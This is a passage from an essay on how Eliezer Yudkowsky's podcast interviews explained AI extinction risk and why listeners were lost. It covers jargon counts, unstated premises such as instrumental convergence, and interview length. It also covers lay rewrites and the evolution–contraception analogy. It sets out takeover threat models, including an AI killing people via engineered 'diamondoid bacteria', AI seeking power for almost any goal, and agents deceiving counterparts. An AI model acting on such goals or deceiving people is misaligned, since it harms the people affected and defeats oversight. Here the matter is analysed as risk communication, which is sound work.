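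A listener was harsher about the EconTalk interview in *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a thread on the debate forum The Motte. The listener, who was "mostly convinced" of the danger, called the interview a train wreck. By this account, Roberts asked why AI would kill everyone, and Yudkowsky responded by asking him to explain why it wouldn't, so that Yudkowsky could find the holes in his answer. The pattern repeated, and Roberts ended up unconvinced. The listener felt sure that Yudkowsky had come across as a crank to anyone new to him.

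The poster recommends a five-minute explanation free of any jargon that "the median congresscritter doesn't already know", and says Yudkowsky should practise it on people who have never heard of him, know no mathematics or programming and haven't read the Sequences. The poster set the five-minute limit because a bored listener will press "next" after that. The poster thought the Patel interview was much better, mostly because Patel knew more and asked better questions.

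This post mentions jargon in its advice, but the poster attributes the problem to the order of the conversation. Asking for an objection is efficient between two people who both know the argument, because it takes them straight to the point where they disagree. But Roberts had to object to a case that his guest had not yet made, and newcomers in the audience heard rebuttals without the argument those rebuttals were meant to defend.

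A LessWrong post, *EconTalk podcast Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI*, reports that the reaction of the show's usual audience was "mixed at best". The writer had read the Sequences and could follow Yudkowsky, but gathered from the show's comments that many listeners had not read them. The writer thought an hour was too short to supply that background. But the post adds that commenters who said they had read the Sequences didn't accept his specific arguments either, so missing background can't be the whole reason listeners disagreed.

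In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope (2023) reports an argument from the economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing critic of Yudkowsky's views. Hanson says that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop their own language, which skeptical outsiders usually don't bother to learn. Outsiders then argue that the belief is implausible in general, without addressing the insiders' specific arguments. If Hanson is right, the language also hurts insiders, because they seldom hear criticism of the steps they rely on. Pope, who works on alignment and knows the language, wrote his post to provide such criticism. He put the chance of doom at about 5%, while MIRI's research leadership put it at over 90%.

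### A word search

The *Full Transcript* covers both the Bankless interview and a later question-and-answer session with the show's audience. No one in either uses the famous insider terms "orthogonality", "corrigibility", "pivotal act" or "instrumental convergence", so those terms can't have confused listeners. "Pivotal act" appears further down the page, in a comment from a LessWrong reader.

The table compares those terms with other specialist phrases, in all of the Bankless material and in the first 24 and a half minutes of the Patel interview.

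| Phrase | Rough meaning | Bankless | Patel, to about 24:30 | Did the speaker explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality, orthogonal | Intelligence and goals can vary separately | 0 | 2 | No |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals lead to the same sub-goals | 0 | 0 | |
| Corrigibility | Willingness to be corrected or switched off | 0 | 0 | |
| Pivotal act | A single act that stops others from building a deadly AI | 0 | 0 | Yudkowsky described one on Bankless without using the name |
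| Giant inscrutable matrices | The tables of numbers that make up a neural network | 8 | 0 | Partly |
| Gradient descent | The method that adjusts those numbers in training | 6 | 1 | No |
| Utility function | A score for how much an agent wants each outcome | 3 | 0 | No |
| Security mindset | The habit of looking for weaknesses before an attacker does | 3 | 0 | Yes, at the second use |
| For loops | Program instructions that repeat a step | 3 | 0 | No |
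| Diamondoid | Built from carbon atoms bonded as in diamond | 3 | 0 | No |
| Hill-climbing | Improving something by small steps, keeping what helps | 2 | 0 | No |
| Information bottleneck | A limit on how much detail gets through a process | 2 | 0 | No |
| Out of distribution | In situations unlike those in training | 1 | 0 | Yudkowsky had illustrated the idea earlier |
| Loss function | The error score that training tries to lower | 0 | 3 | No |
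| Shoggoth | A fictional monster; a nickname for the alien mind that may lie behind a chatbot's friendly manner | 0 | 2 | No |

On Bankless, nine of these phrases occur 31 times in total, 30 of them spoken by Yudkowsky. He also mentioned "Omega", a vastly intelligent being in LessWrong's thought experiments, without saying who that was.

Patel himself brought up orthogonality. Nine minutes in, he announced it as the next topic and went straight to a question about breeding people to be both clever and friendly. The Dwarkesh Podcast also gives it a separate chapter, misspelled "Othogonality", at 2:13:06. Listeners short on time would miss that chapter because it comes before the part Patel recommends to them.

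The evidence for the other two shows is only indirect. None of the chapter titles on Fridman's page for the episode contains any of the four terms. The page lists *AGI Ruin* first among the resources mentioned, so a newcomer who clicked on it would have found an essay that refers newcomers to other material. The topic tags for the EconTalk episode include "gradient descent" but none of the four terms. Titles and tags are poor evidence of what people said over several hours, so the absence of the four terms is certain only for Bankless.

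Most of the other phrases on Bankless probably lost few listeners. A listener who doesn't know what a matrix is can still tell that "giant inscrutable matrices" are large and that nobody understands them. When Yudkowsky warned that someone would steal a limited AI and take "the bounds off the for loops", the context made it fairly clear that the thief would remove its limits. He explained security mindset through the way careful engineers store passwords, which suited a cryptocurrency audience. He also checked that the hosts knew the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know, before using it to explain superintelligence.

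The failure to explain "gradient descent" mattered more. Yudkowsky's case that developers can't choose an AI's goals depends on how training works. He told the hosts that natural selection had failed to make humans want what it selected them for, and that gradient descent might do even worse, but he never said what gradient descent was. Listeners therefore had no way to judge whether the two processes were alike.

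His description of how an AI might kill everyone was also hard to follow. In a few sentences he went from an emailed order for proteins to a new kind of ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins), then to covalent bonds, Van der Waals forces and diamondoid bacteria, and finally to everybody on Earth falling over dead. A chemist might follow this, but most other people wouldn't understand how the technical steps led to the deaths.

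The absence of the famous terms may even mean that the explanation behind them was missing too. In MIRI's transcript of the 2018 Sam Harris interview, a section headed "Orthogonal capabilities and goals in AI" runs for 28 minutes. The next section, partly on instrumental convergence, takes another 15 before the conversation reaches the alignment problem. Bankless listeners heard neither the terms nor that groundwork. Hearing a term like "instrumental convergence" also lets newcomers look up the idea after the show.

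### Unexplained words and unstated premises

Listeners usually notice when a speaker uses a word they don't know, and defining it often takes only a few seconds. An unstated premise is harder to detect because the listener understands the whole sentence. But they lack a reason to believe it, and may conclude that the speaker has no reason either.

Replacing a difficult word with its definition is one way to tell whether vocabulary or missing background has confused the listener. Yudkowsky told the Bankless hosts that people were not in the AI's utility function because the programmers did not know how to put them there. In plain words, the AI doesn't care about people because its programmers didn't know how to make it care. This is easier to understand, but now the listener will wonder how programmers could fail to control what their own program cares about. The speaker still has to supply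 the missing background, which is that developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line.

Other sentences in the interview have no difficult words. When Adams asked why the AI would hate people, Yudkowsky replied that it wouldn't, but "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else". This explains why a machine might kill without hatred, but it assumes the machine would want so much material that it would use the atoms in people. Instrumental convergence is meant to explain why it would.

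The same is true of the pivotal act he described. Near the end of the interview he said that something capable of saving the world might "turn all the GPUs and the server clusters into Rubik's cubes". He explained in passing that somebody else would build another AI a few weeks later. He returned to the example in the question-and-answer session and twice told people not to try it. Listeners who know what GPUs are can follow the sentence, but avoiding the term "pivotal act" did not make the idea sound less strange. Listeners would also need to understand why a group that had built a safe AI would still be in danger from other people's AIs, and the aside that explained this was easy to miss.

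Hidden jargon combines the two problems, since the listener knows the word but not the sense the speaker intends. On Bankless, Yudkowsky said that the researcher Paul Christiano was the person who disagreed with him and held "a coherent technical view". Nobody would put "technical" in a glossary, but Yudkowsky was using it to say whose disagreement counted. A commenter under the transcript asked what the word meant, since Yudkowsky's own arguments seemed to be mostly verbal and often analogies. Yudkowsky replied by defending his criticism of another researcher, François Chollet, and the commenter asked again what makes a view technical.

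The complaint about vocabulary is partly right, but it doesn't apply to the four famous terms on Bankless, because nobody used them there. Explaining gradient descent in a sentence or two would have helped. The unstated premises mattered most, especially the claim that a machine with almost any goal would seek more resources. The LessWrong commenter missed the same step in the Fridman interview.

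### Listeners from outside the forums

Nearly all of these complaints come from people who posted on forums where Yudkowsky's ideas are familiar, and many of them were guessing how strangers had reacted. A reader of the Bankless transcript wrote that Yudkowsky's "nerdy/rationalist-y" tangents and idioms put up walls between him and other people. Someone who replied claimed a "complete outsider's perspective" but wrote comfortably about "Foom", an insider term for an AI that rapidly makes itself far more intelligent. People like this are good at noticing a skipped step because they know what should have been there, but they are less reliable about which words would puzzle a stranger.

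Questions from strangers are better evidence. The Bankless hosts collected questions from their audience for the follow-up session. The ones they put to Yudkowsky were about his reasoning, and nobody asked what a word meant.

One listener saw a huge hole in the argument because an AI has no body and would need people to do things for it in the physical world. Yudkowsky agreed that it might begin by getting people to help, but said it would then build its own machines. When the hosts wondered whether this required better robots than anyone has, he replied that the AI only had to be clever enough to invent the technology. The disagreement was about how much a mind can achieve by thinking, and an AI doom proponent who takes the answer for granted may not realize that it needs defending.

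Another listener asked why an AI wouldn't just leave Earth and ignore people. Yudkowsky answered that it could if it wanted to, but that it could colonize the universe slightly earlier by using up the energy on the Earth's surface. This reply also uses ordinary words, but it assumes that the AI would want to colonize the universe. Someone who pictures a machine with modest goals wouldn't know why it would want that.

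Members of the show's online community also suggested that an AI trained on human writing would absorb human values. But understanding a value is different from caring about it. Yudkowsky made that point when he said there was no obvious way to put the AI's knowledge of morality in charge of its planning, but he surrounded it with remarks that "valid morality under reflection" would not be a clearly labeled "primitive chunk" in the simplest theory of human decisions. In this case the vocabulary did obscure the premise that the questioners were missing.

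Two newcomers who posted in the LessWrong discussion of the Fridman episode had similar trouble. One, a regular Fridman listener who knew only a little of Yudkowsky's work, had no difficulty with "gradient descent" or "loss function", but objected that the story of a mind in a box among aliens assumed its own conclusion, that an AI would be alien to us. The listener suggested that a system trained on human writing might be more like a human genius in a world of slower humans, and that such a genius would probably not want to kill them all. Someone replied that humans occupy a small part of the range of possible minds, and linked to a LessWrong essay that was then 15 years old.

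The other newcomer asked why the mind in the box would be impatient with slower beings when software has no lifespan. The thought experiment is presumably meant to show that a faster mind can do a great deal of planning before anyone reacts, whether or not it is impatient. The newcomer mistook a claim about speed for a claim about emotion, which a glossary would not have prevented.

A listener to the Patel interview asked a similar question in *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast*, a LessWrong discussion that uses the show's former name. The listener wanted to know whether Yudkowsky, in proposing to augment humans as a way out of the danger, meant higher productivity, new drugs or help with new technology. Yudkowsky had called in plain words for making people smarter, but the listener still couldn't tell what the smarter people were supposed to do.

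These questions have their own bias, because the Bankless hosts chose which ones to ask, few people like to admit in public that they don't know a word, and anyone who was completely lost probably stopped listening and never wrote in. Vocabulary could have driven away many people without leaving any record of it. But some people had other reasons for not listening. In the Motte thread, an EconTalk regular says they skipped the episode because they were tired of "AI doomerism" and its talk of paperclips. They give up on such episodes after reading the description or hearing the first few minutes, and would rather hear about an exciting future.

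Professional commentators outside the forums don't necessarily complain about jargon either. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the columnist Richard Hanania describes a conflict between two rules of thumb, trusting doomers who seem smart and arrogant and trusting Robin Hanson. He tried to get both Yudkowsky and Hanson onto his podcast. Only Hanson appeared, and he put the chance that a fast AI takeoff would end the world at less than 1%. Hanania first asked whom to believe, which is reasonable when you can't check the premises yourself. Simpler words would help with that only if they made the premises easier to check.

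Yudkowsky's later appearance on Chris Williamson's popular podcast *Modern Wisdom* got a warmer reception. In the LessWrong post *Foyle's Shortform*, Foyle calls it the best explanation of the danger that Yudkowsky had given. Foyle credits sharper analogies, a less unusual manner and a host who kept him on track, and doesn't mention his vocabulary. According to a passage quoted in the same thread, the sticking point for some people is the idea that a machine would end up with motivations of its own.

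## The view that the ideas are far from common knowledge and need time

A listener can know every word a guest uses and still lack several of the ideas behind them. On this view, no choice of words will make the extinction argument short, so Yudkowsky needs several hours and a host who knows the subject well enough to notice which idea is missing and ask about it.

Yudkowsky said something similar on *Bankless* about Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" argument, telling the hosts it had no good simplification. Roughly, Hanson argues that some civilizations spread quickly through space and leave no room for new ones, which would explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. That summary is easy to read but gives no reason to believe it. A reader would also need to know why the present counts as early, when the universe is almost 14 billion years old, and why an early arrival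 needs explaining. MIRI's six-sentence version of the extinction argument has the same limitation, since most of what might persuade someone is in the support for each sentence.

### How missed steps add up

If an argument has ten steps and a listener has a 90% chance of following each one, the chance of following all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% per step, it falls to about 11%. A guest can therefore seem fairly clear at every step and still lose most of the audience by the end.

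A good host could make a large difference. If the host notices half the steps a listener would have missed and gets the guest to explain them, the share of listeners who follow each step rises from 90% to 95%, and about 60% follow the whole argument instead of 35%.

These numbers are only an illustration, and multiplying them assumes that someone who follows one step is no more likely than anyone else to follow the next, which isn't true of real listeners. If 90% of an audience had all the background and the rest had none, the same 90% would follow every step, and so the whole argument. The calculation also leaves out the chance to go back over something, which is one of the main advantages of a long conversation.

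The 2018 Sam Harris interview gives a rough idea of the time required. Its sections on orthogonality and instrumental convergence together took 43 minutes. At that pace, six steps would take a little over two hours, although some steps are harder than others and the instrumental convergence section also covered other topics.

### Patel's four hours

Patel had read Yudkowsky's earlier writing and brought objections from other people's writing, but they still misunderstood each other about orthogonality for more than two hours. At 2:13:00 Yudkowsky asked whether Patel was going to bring up orthogonality. Patel thought he already had, with his early questions about breeding and evolution. Yudkowsky explained that those questions were about a different subject, how a training process shapes the motives of whatever it trains. They would probably never have discovered the misunderstanding in a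 77-minute interview.

Yudkowsky then defined orthogonality much as Bostrom does, and said that if Patel already believed it, there might not be much to discuss. Patel did believe it. Within about a minute, he had explained that he thought wildly inhuman goals were possible but doubted that they were likely, given how evolution turned out and how developers train AI.

Patel next read out an objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson wrote that if orthogonality is true in practice, people can't regard education as a way to become morally better. Yet education, he wrote, seems to have improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. Yudkowsky agreed that this happens to humans. He then described aliens, much like the nest-building ones in the story *Orthogonality*, who care about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. As the pebble sorters get smarter, they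 get better at judging heaps.

Yudkowsky said that humans are more complicated because they have many desires that can conflict. Someone who has to kill to stay alive may come to feel differently about killing than someone rich enough never to need to. Someone who already has empathy can also empathize more as they understand other people better. But these changes depend on what the person was like to begin with, and a different kind of mind could change in some other way as it learned, or keep the same goals.

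The definition of orthogonality doesn't include any of this. Yudkowsky explained it to answer an objection Patel had raised. Patel then asked what a mind would need to start with to improve the way humans do. Yudkowsky said there was no short list, and that if there were one, it would be the plan for alignment. The whole exchange took about seven minutes.

Patel had got Yudkowsky to explain instrumental convergence in the same way 34 minutes into the interview. He suggested that humans seek power largely because their ancestors' environment rewarded it, so an AI might not. Yudkowsky answered that power is useful for almost any goal, which he called a fact about the world and not about one kind of mind. A LessWrong commenter had found this step missing from the Fridman interview. Yudkowsky explained it in only a few sentences once Patel raised the right doubt.

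The extra time sometimes changed Patel's mind a little. Late in the interview he said he distrusted abstract reasoning that leads to wild conclusions, and compared such reasoning to a theologian's case for the rapture. Yudkowsky asked whether he expected things that copy themselves to give way to intelligent things that design other intelligent things. Patel said he did, and Yudkowsky pointed out that the same distrust would rule out that change too. "That's actually a really good point," Patel said, though he thought it left open how and when the change would happen. They spent about seven minutes on this objection.

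Yudkowsky and Patel still disagreed about how likely AI is to have inhuman goals. Yudkowsky said that aliens who had watched 10,000 planets build AI could predict fairly well where training leads, but that people have no such record and are guessing much more blindly. Patel was dissatisfied with a theory that predicted extinction so confidently but almost nothing before it. Yudkowsky replied that an ending can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as someone playing the Go program AlphaGo can expect to lose without knowing how. By this point Patel understood the position well, and the extra time had made the disagreement clearer but had not settled it.

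### Klein's hour

Klein had a little over an hour and a general audience. He was prepared, and one LessWrong commenter describes him as among the mainstream commentators most sympathetic to worries about extinction. His interview therefore differs from Patel's mostly in length and audience, although the two also took place two and a half years apart.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who rejects Yudkowsky's conclusion, played clips of the interview and responded to them in *The Case Against Superintelligence*, an episode of his podcast. In one clip, Klein remarks that the book's title doesn't give everyone a 1 to 4% chance of dying, and asks why Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is so likely. Yudkowsky calls it a "straight line extrapolation". He says the AI gets what it most wants, which isn't people living happily ever after, so they die. He adds that builders who put a skyscraper on top of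 an ant heap aren't trying to kill the ants.

Klein had asked why the probability was high. Yudkowsky's answer assumed two claims that someone who expected a low probability would dispute, that the AI would achieve its goals and that its main goal would leave no place for people. The ant example explained how a machine could kill people without hating them, which Klein hadn't asked. A listener who thought developers would probably get an AI's goals roughly right had no new reason to think otherwise. A full answer would have had to cover steps 3, 4 and 5 of MIRI's argument, which is a lot to fit into one reply.

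Newport understood the ant analogy and gave his own example of an AI that dams the world's rivers for electricity and floods people along the way. But in his summary of Yudkowsky's case, people can't predict or control AI systems, so powerful ones will kill everyone "basically by accident". This summary omits instrumental convergence, and without that, extinction sounds like an industrial accident that better engineering could prevent. Newport chose the clips to rebut them, so Yudkowsky may have said more about this elsewhere in the interview.

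The same comparison can work when it comes at the right moment. A commenter on LessWrong described trying to explain the danger to their father, who concluded that giving powerful tools to people with different values was risky but wouldn't end humanity. The commenter realized from this reply that their father was still thinking about bad people using AI, and explained that the AI's own goals could be the problem. They then compared the danger to building a highway over an anthill, and that helped. A podcast guest can't hear the audience's replies, so the host has to guess what they would be.

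Another remark confused Newport because he lacked background. About an hour into the interview, Klein asked about critics who think AI progress is stalling well short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky said he'd had to tell "these Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn". In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport took this to mean that only the original believers were allowed to discuss the subject. A commenter on his site explained that some people first heard of AI through large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and assume that if these can't reach superintelligence, nothing can. Yudkowsky, in the commenter's account, has been around long enough to know that there are other kinds of AI, which researchers would try next. The joke contains no technical terms, but listeners need to know this history already to understand its point.

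Newport's main complaint was that Yudkowsky skipped the first step, arguing that anyone would succeed in building superintelligence, and went straight to why it would be bad. Newport compares this to lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned tyrannosaurus without explaining why anyone would soon be able to clone one. The same commenter replied that talks about fences would make sense if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars trying to clone one and many of them thought they would succeed. That reply is reasonable, but Klein's listeners needed to hear something like it in the interview.

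Some exchanges needed little time. Yudkowsky said that no programmer had chosen to make ChatGPT advise a suicidal teenager to keep a warning sign hidden, a case from a newspaper article listed in the notes to The Ezra Klein Show. Klein objected that the company had probably given the system specific rules against this. Yudkowsky agreed and said the problem was that the rules hadn't worked. Within a few sentences, Klein's objection had brought out a missing step in the argument, that developers can't reliably control what they train.

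### How people reacted to the Klein interview

A LessWrong user reported that some of the most upvoted comments on the interview called Yudkowsky a poor communicator. Another saw "lots of people" in the video's comments saying he was confusing and answered everything too technically or with metaphors. One commenter thought most people don't know evolution well enough for his comparison with it to work.

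The strongest complaint came from a commenter who had been looking forward to the episode and spent most of it "tearing my hair out in frustration". Their friend, a fan of Klein, volunteered that he had been "lost" and hadn't understood Yudkowsky. The commenter thought Yudkowsky wasn't answering Klein's questions and kept turning to analogies with no obvious connection to them. They expected listeners to come away thinking the case itself was muddled.

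Another commenter blamed the format. Yudkowsky had impressed them in longer interviews, where he had time to learn how the host was thinking and choose analogies to fit. They also liked it when he asked interviewers to play the rogue AI, because "you can really hear the gears turning in their heads". They thought the conversation with Klein was shorter and less connected, which left too much inferential distance for many of the answers to make sense.

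One LessWrong user called the interview close to ideal for listeners outside the community, because Klein was skeptical but sympathetic and kept the conversation moving. Someone replied that their girlfriend's boss had no fixed opinion beforehand and found it convincing. That boss and the friend who got lost are the only listeners in these discussions who clearly came from outside the community. Both accounts are secondhand, so we can't infer from them how most of Klein's audience reacted.

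### Where more time doesn't help

The Fridman interview lasted 3 hours 23 minutes and the host was an AI researcher, but people still complained that it had skipped a basic step. Someone who thinks the format matters could reply that a host has to know this particular argument, not just AI, and stay on a point until it is finished. That is plausible, but it means that the length of the interview matters less than how the host uses the time. Patel got a clear account of instrumental convergence in the first 35 minutes because he raised the doubt that it addresses.

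More time might not have fixed some of the problems in the Klein interview either. One commenter thought it went wrong about halfway through, when Klein suggested that current systems are already roughly aligned and Yudkowsky seemed too contemptuous of the idea to engage with it.

Long interviews have a drawback too, because most people won't listen for four hours. Suppose that 60% of an audience finishes a one-hour interview and 11% of those follow every step, which is 6.6% of the audience. If only 10% finish a four-hour interview, 60% of them would have to follow every step for it to get through to nearly as many people. These figures are also made up, but length can put off even people who care about the subject. In the thread where Foyle praised the Chris Williamson interview, someone wrote that listening to the whole thing didn't seem worth the time and asked for the highlights.

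A long conversation can be poorly organized. In the LessWrong discussion *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast*, one reader wished Yudkowsky had spent the time on a complete paper with definitions and references. Another had searched the transcript for new arguments and complained that, because it was speech, it wasn't even grammatical. An essay may have served these readers better, because they could return to a difficult step without searching through four hours of talk.

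A prepared host may also be best for listeners who already know the basics. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum called the Patel interview the most accessible in-depth introduction to Yudkowsky's thinking they had seen, though still "not very easy", and asked for future discussions to have more knowledgeable participants. That would help those listeners, but two people who share background tend not to explain it. When Yudkowsky told Patel about the pebble sorters, he never said that the correct heaps were the prime numbers, and Patel didn't ask.

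Yudkowsky's ideas may have spread mainly among people who needed less explanation. In *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a participant suggests that his ideas caught on better than those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil because they seemed credible to people in Silicon Valley who were already fluent in the language of science and technology. For other listeners to follow an interview, the host needs to know the argument well enough to notice a missing step and be willing to ask about steps that seem obvious to both host and guest.

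## The view that the argument can be put in plain words

Some people who agree that the 2023 interviews lost listeners think a short, accurate version of the argument for lay people is possible, without four hours and an expert host. Several of them have tried to write or record one. They disagree about whether it should rely on comparisons, on a few core ideas or on things that AI systems have already done.

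### Three ways to simplify badly

A short text in ordinary words can still confuse people. *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay*, which appeared on LessWrong in 2024 ("Yud" is Yudkowsky), blames people who shorten and simplify an argument without thinking enough about how much information it contains. The writer describes three faults:

- The text uses concepts that make sense only to someone who already has most of the background.
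- It keeps details that distract from the main point.
- It is so compressed that it no longer sounds like a human being.

A poster for the campaign group Pause AI was meant to show how AGI differs from an AI that does one task. A distracting detail on it led the writer's partner to think that an AGI is an AI that makes a chess AI. An AGI could do that, but it is general because of the range of things it can do.

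The text that didn't sound human was a summary by Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, and Nathan Young. They argued that people should worry about smarter machines because of what humans have done to other apes. They wrote that an orangutan controls juice with a stick while humans control the orangutan, and asked whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. The writer replaces the orangutan with a chimpanzee, a more familiar animal and a closer relative, and drops the stick and the juice. The writer then says that humans dominate chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, gives examples, and asks whether chimpanzees are better off for having a more intelligent species around.

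Another summary by Grace and Young had the problem with concepts. The writer expected most people to know every word of its second point and still not understand it, and replaced the summary with four steps:

1. So far, people have mostly developed technology by understanding the systems it depends on.
2. Today's AI comes from machine learning. The computer learns to produce the outputs people want, but nobody tells it how, and often nobody knows why it behaves as it does.
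3. Since people don't understand how an AI works, it could easily behave in unpredictable and unwanted ways.
4. If the AI is powerful, that behavior could be catastrophic.

The writer also asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a version. Claude wrote that developers repeatedly tweak random systems until the systems "do what we want". A commenter preferred this because "output" is a programming term that the average person wouldn't understand here. So a text written specifically to help lay readers still contained hidden jargon.

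The four steps keep only part of MIRI's argument. They include the first half of MIRI's step 3, that developers don't specify how an AI works. But they reduce the claim that superintelligence is coming to an "if", and the claim that it would kill everyone to "could be catastrophic". The rewrite also leaves out why an AI would have goals, why those goals would conflict with people's, and why developers couldn't fix the problem after the first accident. A skeptic could also point out that people took aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

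The writer suggests a useful test, which is to imagine how a listener would summarize what they have learned. Someone who understood the four steps perfectly would say that AI is powerful, that nobody really understands it and that it might do something terrible. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why MIRI expects extinction.

The writer admits that the advice rests on instinct and conversations, not a rigorous test. Grace and Young's original summaries had gone through such a test, in which the unclear one did worse than average and the orangutan one was middling. A drama teacher and trivia host commented that of about 100 people they deal with regularly, perhaps 10 would understand the rewritten examples with 20 seconds of attention. The writer found 10% believable and called 90% "an extremely ambitious goal". Another commenter thought it was a mistake to look for the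 perfect message and preferred to talk with people and adjust to their replies, which is close to the view that the argument needs a long conversation.

### Comparisons or core ideas

Replacing the orangutan with a chimpanzee still leaves the argument relying on a comparison. The LessWrong commenter who explained the danger to their father would rather teach short versions of the core ideas, such as instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis. They think Yudkowsky's earlier explanations sometimes backfired because he relied too much on metaphor and too little on the argument's logic.

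Teaching the idea lets listeners apply it themselves. Once they know that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, they can work out what this means for an AI that designs medicines. This is harder for listeners who have only heard the analogy of ants under a skyscraper, because they have to guess which features of the ants' situation matter.

People guess differently about what an example is meant to show. A reader of The Argument, an online magazine, objected to Yudkowsky's fondness for using horses as an example. People mostly control the number of horses, but many much less intelligent organisms are not under human control at all. The reader's example is *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that spreads malaria. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the more intelligent party always wins, but it doesn't address MIRI's point about horses, which is that a stronger party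 may stop trading with a weaker one when something better comes along.

Still, the anthill comparison helped the commenter's father, and the commenter concluded that analogies work best when they support a precise idea rather than replace it.

### Evolution and contraception

The comparison with evolution takes more explaining than the ones with ants or horses. It supports a claim many listeners doubt, that training will give an AI the wrong goals.

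Natural selection keeps the genes of creatures that leave more descendants. If natural selection had a goal, it would be for creatures to have as many descendants as possible. But it couldn't give people that goal. It could only preserve urges that happened to lead to surviving children at the time, such as the desire for sex. For most of human history, people who followed these urges had children. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception, which let them satisfy the urge without having children. Even biologists, who know exactly what selection favors, use contraception, so the cause isn't a misunderstanding.

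| In evolution | In AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Leaving many descendants | Doing what the developers reward |
| Urges that used to lead to descendants | Drives that lead to good scores during training |
| Contraception | Something the AI can do only once it is more capable |

Nate Soares gave a long version of this comparison in an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* (Greenberg, 2025, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*). He says that if people cared about reproduction for its own sake, they would compete to get into sperm and egg banks as hard as they compete over higher education.

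Soares then uses the comparison to explain why today's helpful chatbots don't reassure him. Someone watching early humans might have thought they cared about having descendants, or only about things that led to descendants. Early humans would have plenty of children either way, so the children aren't evidence for either theory. Similarly, an AI that cares about helping people and an AI with some stand-in goal would both be helpful most of the time. He therefore looks at cases where the two theories predict different behavior, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though they will say, if asked, that nobody should do that.

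In a made-up example, if both kinds of AI behave well in 99% of conversations, good conversations don't change the odds, no matter how many there are. If the stand-in kind is three times as likely to show some strange failure, a person who starts at even odds and sees that failure should move to 3 to 1, or 75%, that the AI is the stand-in kind.

But if strange failures count as evidence for stand-in goals, then fewer failures must count at least slightly against them. Greenberg twice raised the progress developers had made in controlling their models between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Soares answered with the two theories, and later said that developers' current tools can only hide such problems. If he is right, the improvement is weak evidence, but a listener has to take his word for that.

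Listeners need a good deal of background to follow the comparison. They need to know that natural selection has no wishes, so "instruction" is only a figure of speech. They also need to know that selection favors leaving descendants, and favors health or happiness only as far as they contribute to that. MIRI's junk food example, which Soares also uses, can obscure this second point because it sounds like a story about people damaging their health.

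Listeners also have to recognize that the AI corresponds to the humans in the story, and that people correspond to natural selection. Most people approve of contraception, so they may instead hear a happy story about humans escaping a blind process. Someone who hears it that way may understand every sentence and still miss the warning.

Some people on LessWrong doubt that evolutionary comparisons work on ordinary listeners. One commenter on the 2024 essay warned that people who aren't used to thought experiments will object that orangutans can't invent humans, and won't follow the rest of the argument without a more gradual explanation. Another thought the objection had merit, arguing that because orangutans didn't invent humans and AI training is very different from evolution, human evolution provides "~0 bits of evidence" on how AI will turn out.

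Both were discussing the ape comparison, which is about what a more intelligent species does to a less intelligent one. The contraception comparison is about what training does to goals. An audience may hear both comparisons within a few minutes and has to keep them apart. The complaint about training methods also applies to the contraception comparison, which depends on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection.

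### Robert Wright's attempts to explain it

Robert Wright is unusually well placed to explain the comparison. He wrote *The Moral Animal*, a bestselling introduction to evolutionary psychology, and has followed AI as a journalist since the 1980s. In October 2025 he discussed Yudkowsky's case with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and agrees with Yudkowsky. In Wright (2025), *Rationalism and AI Doomerism*, the chapter "Decoding Yudkowsky's key Darwinian metaphor" lasts almost 12 minutes, about a quarter of the free part of the episode. If Wright gives the metaphor that long, a guest on a general podcast can't expect to explain it in a sentence.

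Knowing about evolution had even misled Wright on another step. In June 2026 he recalled asking Yudkowsky, in an interview about 15 years earlier, why an AI would seek power when humans do so because of their evolutionary history. According to Shapira, in *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*, Wright said the conversation hadn't been long enough for Yudkowsky to convince him. Patel raised the same doubt in 2023. The doubt comes naturally to anyone who thinks in evolutionary terms, but the answer, that power is useful for almost any goal, has nothing to do with evolution. So a speaker who uses evolution to explain where an AI's goals come from must ask listeners to stop thinking about evolution when the subject turns to power.

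Wright thinks experts are bad at judging what ordinary people know, and says the same of himself on subjects he has known too long. He told Shapira he had made one part of Yudkowsky's argument much more accessible than Yudkowsky had. His book *The God Test* came out that month, and Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve* describes the book's intended readers as "your aunts and uncles". Wright argues there that training a language model is at least as much a process of natural selection as of learning. If that is right, the comparison with evolution is stronger than the LessWrong commenter thought.

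One of Wright's examples needs no biology. If an AI agent negotiates a book deal for him and nobody else has made an offer, he wants it to hide that from the publisher and hint that he is having lunch with a rival. People will therefore choose AI agents that deceive, even if AI has no tendency of its own to do so. This is easy to understand and believe, but Wright carefully distinguishes it from instrumental convergence. The example explains why people might build deceptive machines on purpose, while Yudkowsky argues that machines would deceive people even if nobody wanted them to.

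Wright and Shapira returned to the subject in March 2026 and covered it much faster. The chapter that Wright (2026) calls "The Darwinian case for AI doom" takes less than three and a half minutes. In Shapira's release of the same conversation, *I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job*, that stretch is titled 'The "Can It" and "Will It" Framework for AI Doom'. Most of MIRI's steps fit under these two questions. Whether AI will become powerful enough to defeat people belongs under "can it", and where its goals come from and why they would lead to conflict belong under "will it". Only the last step, that there are no second chances, fits under neither.

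### Grown, not crafted

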